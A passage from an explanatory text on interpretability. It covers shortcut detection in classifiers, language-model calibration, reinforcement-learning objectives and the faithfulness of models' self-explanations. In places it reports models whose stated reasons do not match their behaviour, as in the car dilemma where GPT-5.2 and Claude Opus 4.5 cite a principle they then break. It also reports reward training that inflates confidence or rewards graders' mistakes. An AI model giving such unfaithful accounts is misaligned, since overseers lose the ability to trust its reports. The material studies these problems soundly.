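Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up values read from one graph for each feature and for each of a few pairs of features. Its AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. The graphs again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these two groups also received earlier or more aggressive care.

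An expert can repair such a model by setting a graph to zero or redrawing it. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less reliable, because wheezing or chronic lung disease could then act as proxies for asthma. The redrawn value has to come from medical knowledge, since the data contain few asthma patients who did not receive intensive care.

### Whether explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects

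The asthma pattern stood out because doctors know that asthma is dangerous. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help people who don't already suspect a particular shortcut. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays or name dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

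To confirm that a network relied on a planted signal, they added the signal to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the class associated with the signal. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% moved, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

When an image contained the tag, the attribution maps of both spurious and normal networks highlighted it. The table shows how similar the maps were to one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. Each cell gives the score for networks that relied on the tag, then the score for networks that ignored it.

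| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the gradient maps highlighted the tag more clearly when the network ignored it than when the network relied on it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of reliance. For the blurred background, none of the four methods reliably indicated whether the network relied on it.

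An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On such images, the maps of spurious and normal networks had similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no clear warning. On their scale, scores up to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But an auditor usually has no normal network to compare with, and no map can highlight a tag that is absent from the image.

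Their study of 200 users is more direct evidence. Participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user defines in advance, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction.

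| Explanation shown | Median rating of spurious network, no warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only the users who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious network. The other explanations made users more hesitant, but a rating of 3 means they were undecided, and users of influence functions also gave the normal network a 3. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation method.

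The COVID-19 study is consistent with these results. DeGrave and colleagues suspected confounding before they drew any maps, because they knew how earlier groups had assembled their data. To identify which networks relied on a spurious signal, Adebayo and colleagues added the signal to images, and this worked even for the blur, which the maps failed to show. Once someone suspects a particular shortcut, changing the input is a better test than any of these maps, but working out which shortcut to suspect is harder than testing for it.

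### Generating the list of suspects

Recent systems try to automate that part. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does so for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of a negation, each written as a one-line program. The system runs these programs to count how often each pattern occurs with each label, and keeps the patterns whose association with a label also holds in a separate part of the data. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and the system checks whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

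They applied this to classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The system found ten patterns in the training data. The network BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar network with stronger pretraining, relied on six. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no", the odds of the associated label were ten times higher, yet neither network relied on this pattern. A correlation in the training data therefore doesn't show that a model uses it.

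The system can only find shortcuts that a one-line program can express, so it misses those based on topic or style. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that a rewrite may change more than the pattern. When several patterns occur together, the system removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a system that looks for recurring concepts in the explanations of many recordings. In tests with planted sounds, it correctly named the shortcut in three of the four cases where a model had learned one. In the fourth, it reported a continuous sound when the shortcut was wind. It reported no shortcuts for models that had not learned one. These results are more encouraging than those of Adebayo and colleagues, but they include only four cases with a shortcut, and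 distinct sound events may be easier to name than a blurred background.

### An audit in five steps

1. List the suspected shortcuts. The best sources are people who know how the data came about, who can say what else differed between positive and negative cases and whether treatment depended on any feature. Some suspects can be checked before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that each detect one property of an image. Those for sharpness and contrast could separate the positive from the negative images in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

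2. Look for the suspects with explanations. Adebayo and colleagues advise using inputs that contain the suspected signal and explaining the class that it predicts. The auditor should look at many cases, because reliance can vary across images and locations, as *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) stresses, and a single summary can hide this. Counterfactuals can help too. Delzer and Bender show one for a classifier of smiling faces that left the mouth alone and made a watermark more opaque. A feature that stands out may still be a harmless suppressor.

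3. Confirm the reliance by changing the input. Adding the signal where it is absent and removing it where it is present should move the score in opposite directions, and by more than random edits of the same size. Swapping one real marker for another is better than blacking it out, which creates an image unlike any in training.

4. Test on data where the correlation breaks. This requires both cases that have the signal without the class and cases that have the class without the signal. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the researchers put a patch on a growing share of the dog pictures in a training set. The networks did worse and worse both on ships with the patch and on dogs without it. Such cases are often scarce. If the letter in the corner misleads on 5% of 200 validation images, only ten images test the model without its help. A model that gets seven of them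 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 35% to 93%.

5. Retrain, then repeat the audit on the new model.

Better data are the most direct remedy. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that every institution in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases. When new data are unavailable, deep feature reweighting retrains only the network's last layer, using a set where each combination of class and shortcut is equally common. Ravuru and Srivastava used their patterns to build such sets for a toxic-comment classifier. BERT's accuracy on its worst-performing group rose from 59% to 72%, close to the 70% an earlier study had reached with hand-labelled groups.

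The size of the smallest group limits this method. In 1,000 X-rays where the letter misleads on 5%, each of the two misleading combinations has about 25 images, so the balanced set has only about 100. Counterfactual knowledge distillation avoids this limit by generating counterfactuals as new training cases. A human expert or a trusted model picks out those in which only the shortcut changed, and these join the training data with their original label. In Delzer and Bender's comparison of five correction methods on images, counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistently effective. They also found that SpRAy, a tool that groups cases by their attribution maps and can replace hand labelling, worked poorly when the misleading cases were very rare.

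### What a clean result shows

Suppose an auditor swaps the side markers in 59 randomly chosen X-rays and the predicted class never changes. By the formula that Chervonenkis used for error rates, the auditor can be 95% confident that the swap would change the class of fewer than 5% of such images. The swap could still change the model's score without changing the class, and the model could still rely on features that the auditor did not test, such as shoulders or blur.

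An audit that finds no shortcut is more convincing if it would have found one that was there. The auditor can check this by repeating Adebayo and colleagues' experiment on a small scale. They plant a shortcut of the suspected kind in a copy of the training data, train a second model on it, and ask a colleague who doesn't know what to look for to audit that model in the same way. If the colleague misses the planted shortcut, then finding none in the real model is weak evidence that it has none.

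Good performance at a new hospital rules out only the shortcuts that fail there, and a model that relies on a confound present in all available data will pass every such test. An audit that finds no problem also applies only to the use it considered. An insurer's auditor could rightly accept the asthma pattern, but a hospital would need a new audit before using the same model to decide whom to admit.

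## Explaining the outputs of language models

For a language model, the label column records the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Developers usually train these models in stages. Pretraining on a very large collection of text produces a base model, and later training on example conversations and rewards turns it into an assistant. The stages train the model to approximate different functions, so explaining an assistant's answer requires knowing what each stage contributes.

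### What next-token training aims at

Pretraining minimises log loss, so its target f* is the conditional distribution of the next token in the training text. Since the log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, f* also determines the probabilities of whole continuations. For a prompt x, it gives each continuation the share it has among texts that begin with x. These probabilities describe what people would write next, even when what they would write is false.

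Suppose 70% of the texts that answer a question give the right answer and 30% repeat the same mistake. The target then gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and the mistake 0.3. A program that samples from a perfectly trained model returns the mistake 30% of the time, while one that always picks the most probable answer is always right. If the shares were reversed, the second program would return the mistake every time, even though the model has zero excess risk.

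The prompt corresponds to the patient's record. If the mistake appears in only 5% of texts that open like a textbook, adding such an opening lowers the target probability of the mistake from 0.3 to 0.05. An attribution that credits the opening is then faithful to the model and correct about the target, but it describes a difference between kinds of text.

### Calibration before and after later training

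A model's probability of 0.7 for an answer may be correct for the training text but may not match how often such answers are true. If, for each question in a test, 70% of the texts gave the true answer, the model's most probable answer would always be true, and its confidence of 70% would be far too low. Researchers have to measure how well confidence matches accuracy on real questions.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration on trivia and mathematics questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Small models get many more answers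 wrong, so they can be well calibrated without being close to the target.

One explanation for calibration in base models is that a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its log loss by adjusting its confidence. For example, if a model is 70% confident on two-answer questions that it gets right 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce this to 0.673. Pretraining should make such a correction if the model can predict, before its first token, how its own answers will be distributed. Models often can't do this when they write out their reasoning first. Base models that did so on mathematics questions were underconfident, because the most common answer was usually right but only a modest share of the samples reached it.

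Later training changes how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
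|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

The average gap rose from 6.2 to 22.0 points, although accuracy improved by almost five points. Asking the models to state their confidence did not remove the difference between base and tuned versions. Average stated confidence was also 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how the researchers asked, when the same answer appeared in the assistant's turn instead of the user's. Whose turn an answer appears in does not affect whether it is true, so part of this confidence is not based on evidence. Moving the answer to the user's turn before asking is an easy way to partly correct this.

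"Instruction tuning" covers several procedures, and their effect on calibration seems to depend more on the loss than on the stage of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained further on example responses were both trained with log loss. Both were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The comparison covers only one family of models, but the result is what the theory predicts.

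Other kinds of calibration can behave differently. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares the randomness of a model's own text with the model's log loss on human text. Instruction tuning reduced the gap between the two in most of the model families tested, but not in Llama 3.

### Why reinforcement learning has a different target

Empirical risk minimisation uses a fixed sample. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The average reward is taken over the model's own answers, whose distribution changes with every update, and there is no recorded outcome for an answer to match. The model is therefore no longer trained to approximate the conditional distribution of a fixed dataset.

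A common objective nevertheless has an exact optimum. Let π₀ be the starting model, π the model in training and r(x, y) the reward for answer y to prompt x. For each prompt, training maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y comes from π, and the Kullback–Leibler term penalises moving away from the starting model. Define

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that π* is the optimum. Substituting its definition turns the objective into

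β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists and control theorists knew this form long before language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose two answers each start with probability 0.5 and have rewards of 1 and 0, with β = 0.5. Their weights are 0.5·e² = 3.69 and 0.5, so the optimal probabilities are 3.69/4.19 = 0.88 and 0.12. The table compares this with two alternatives.

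| Probability of the rewarded answer | Expected reward | KL from the start | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.88 (optimum) | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The reward multiplies the odds of the first answer by e² ≈ 7.4, much as a class weight of 7.4 would in a classifier. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the resulting model as the starting model tilted by the reward.

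The new reference function includes the reward's mistakes. In the earlier example, 30% of texts answer the question wrongly. If the people who score the answers make the same mistake, they give the wrong answer a reward of 1 and the right answer 0. With β = 0.5, the optimal probability of the wrong answer is then 2.22/2.92, or 76%. A model that gives this probability has met its training objective, and a faithful explanation of the model would not show that the answer is wrong.

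Even a reward that is always correct can make a model overconfident. For example, a model might be unable to tell many two-answer questions apart, and start by giving its favoured answer a probability of 0.7, which matches how often that answer is right. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the favoured answer earns 0.7 on average and the other 0.3. With β = 0.5, the optimal odds are (0.7/0.3)·e^(0.4/0.5) = 5.2, so the model becomes 84% confident in an answer that is still right only 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, its confidence exceeds 99%. This may account for some of the overconfidence in instruction-tuned models. Another possible cause is a biased reward. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues in which reward models often favoured confident responses whether or not they were correct.

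A small β can also reduce the variety of answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss of variety to maximising expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. If rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the optimum for a very small β still keeps all the correct answers, in their original proportions to one another. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a model unable to represent this optimum tends to concentrate on a few correct answers. All correct answers earn the same reward, so an explanation of why the model prefers one valid proof to another may describe an accident of training.

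### A model's account of its own answer

People often ask an assistant why it gave an answer. The reply is another output of the same learned function, computed from a longer prompt. Pretraining scores such explanations against text that people wrote, and reward training scores them by what a grader likes. Neither checks them against the computation that produced the answer, so a plausible explanation can score well even if the answer came about in some other way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that these explanations reflect genuine introspection.

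Researchers can test a model's explanation against its behaviour. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) changes one detail of a prompt and checks whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions the detail. In its example, a model judges that Jordan was generous to stay late and finish a colleague's report. A faithful explanation should mention secrecy if inserting "secretly" into the prompt changes the judgement, and should leave it out otherwise. The paper uses this agreement between explanation and behaviour as a training goal, though a model could meet it by mentioning the right word without describing how the word affected the judgement.

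*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies its prediction test to 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, most of them based on real records, such as those of heart patients or employees. The two records in a pair usually differ in one or two features. Five other language models see the answer to one question and predict the answer to the other, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

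(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations helped for every model. They helped most on diabetes records (43% on average) and least on moral dilemmas (6%).

For 5% to 15% of the questions, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead, killing four men, instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. A user who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that the model would let the car continue straight ahead in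 both cases.

Most of the benefit of the explanations doesn't require self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The replacements thus provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The remaining difference was consistent across all five families, which suggests that a model has some access to information that models from other families lack.

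*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that randomness complicates common tests of faithfulness, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates that even a predictor that knew each model's most likely answer would have scored 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured scores were about 35% for both, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. The study was limited to choices between two answers, mostly in settings where a model has no obvious reason to hide anything.

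### Training a model to describe its computation

Developers can add a training stage that compares a model's explanations with its computation, if ordinary training never does so. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended in a hint with a randomly chosen letter, such as "Hint: B". They ran the model with and without the hint to see whether its answer changed, then trained a copy of the model to predict the result of removing the hint.

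| Model that predicts Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of changing an internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

The figures are the shares of new cases in which the prediction was correct about both whether the answer would change and what it would become. The researchers balanced the cases so that about half of the answers changed, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Training made the predictions much more accurate, and a model learned to predict its own answers better than another model learned to predict them.

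This training is empirical risk minimisation with log loss, where the label is the result of an experiment on the model. For hints, the label is close to what a user wants to know. In another task, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, using labels from an imperfect automated method. A model trained on such labels learns to reproduce the method's descriptions, including its errors. The older Llama-3-8B described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internal representations rather than from being the same model.

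The trained copy describes the original model, which stays fixed. It may describe the effect of one kind of hint accurately and still be wrong about other influences. Li and colleagues advise checking such descriptions with experiments when the stakes are high.

### Attribution on prompts and the study of internal components

For a language model, feature attribution scores the tokens of the prompt. It describes f̂ near that prompt and has the same limits as other local explanations. The analyst also has to choose which output to explain. As in other classifiers with one score per class, it is better to explain the difference between the scores of two possible output tokens than the raw score of one. For a long response, the analyst might explain the log-probability of the whole text, but this mixes the reasons for its content with the reasons for its wording.

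Studying a network's internal components gives information about the steps it uses to compute f̂, which f̂ itself does not specify. Two networks can compute the same function by different steps, like the two programs for factorials. Findings about components therefore concern one trained network and may not hold for a retrained network with the same behaviour.

Madsen and colleagues review what the main methods can establish. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as the topic of a text, from the network's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder breaks internal states down into many features, with only a few active at a time. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained with different random seeds find different features, much as attributions can change when a model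 is refitted.

Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses an internal state to produce its output. The researcher runs the network on "Paris is the capital of", replaces one internal state with the corresponding state from "Rome is the capital of", and checks whether the output changes from "France" to "Italy". If it does, the replaced state affects the answer. But patching can give the network a combination of states that may never occur on any real input, a problem that also arises when an analyst permutes correlated features.

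Some tests compare a model's own explanation with its internal components. *NeuroFaith* (2025) scores an explanation by what proportion of the concepts it mentions matter inside the model. This penalises invented reasons but not omissions, so an explanation that mentions one minor influence and leaves out the decisive one would get a perfect score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

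### Language models built to be interpretable

Madsen and colleagues argue that these methods struggle because ordinary training gives a network no reason to have parts that people can interpret. They built such parts into Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. An automated system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad topics to tone. Just before the output layer, the model replaces its internal state with a sum of contributions from these known concepts, from a larger set of unknown concepts without labels, and from a remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score of any token y splits exactly:

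score(y) = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

An explanation based on this sum needs no fitted approximation, but it is exact only for the last step. How the prompt activates a concept still depends on a large network that nobody can interpret, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim to make the whole model understandable. A concept's label can also be incomplete. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. A reader would then misunderstand what had contributed, even though the calculated contribution was right.

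They report that concepts account for 88% of the prediction after the main training and 89% after instruction tuning. These figures include the unknown concepts, so the share from concepts that a reader can name is smaller. The figures also use the absolute value of each contribution. For example, if the known concepts add 3 to a token's score, the unknown ones subtract 2 and the remainder adds 1, the concept share is 5/6, or 83%, although the remainder equals half of the final score of 2.

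Because each concept has a fixed direction in the model's internal space, a user can add that direction and check whether the text changes as expected. This was unreliable in the pretrained model, where about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions. After a short training phase on such interventions, the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Text quality was still below the 1.59 that the pretrained model achieved when the researchers described the concept in the prompt instead.

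Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the design reduces accuracy. They trained small models with and without the concept layer, using amounts of computing that spanned a factor of about a thousand, and found that the loss of accuracy did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% below the mean for six open models of similar size, whose averages ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, 26% below the mean of 45.4% for five such models. Because the other models used more computing, it is hard to say how much of either gap is due to the concept layer. A direct comparison would need an eight-billion-parameter model without the layer, trained on the same text.
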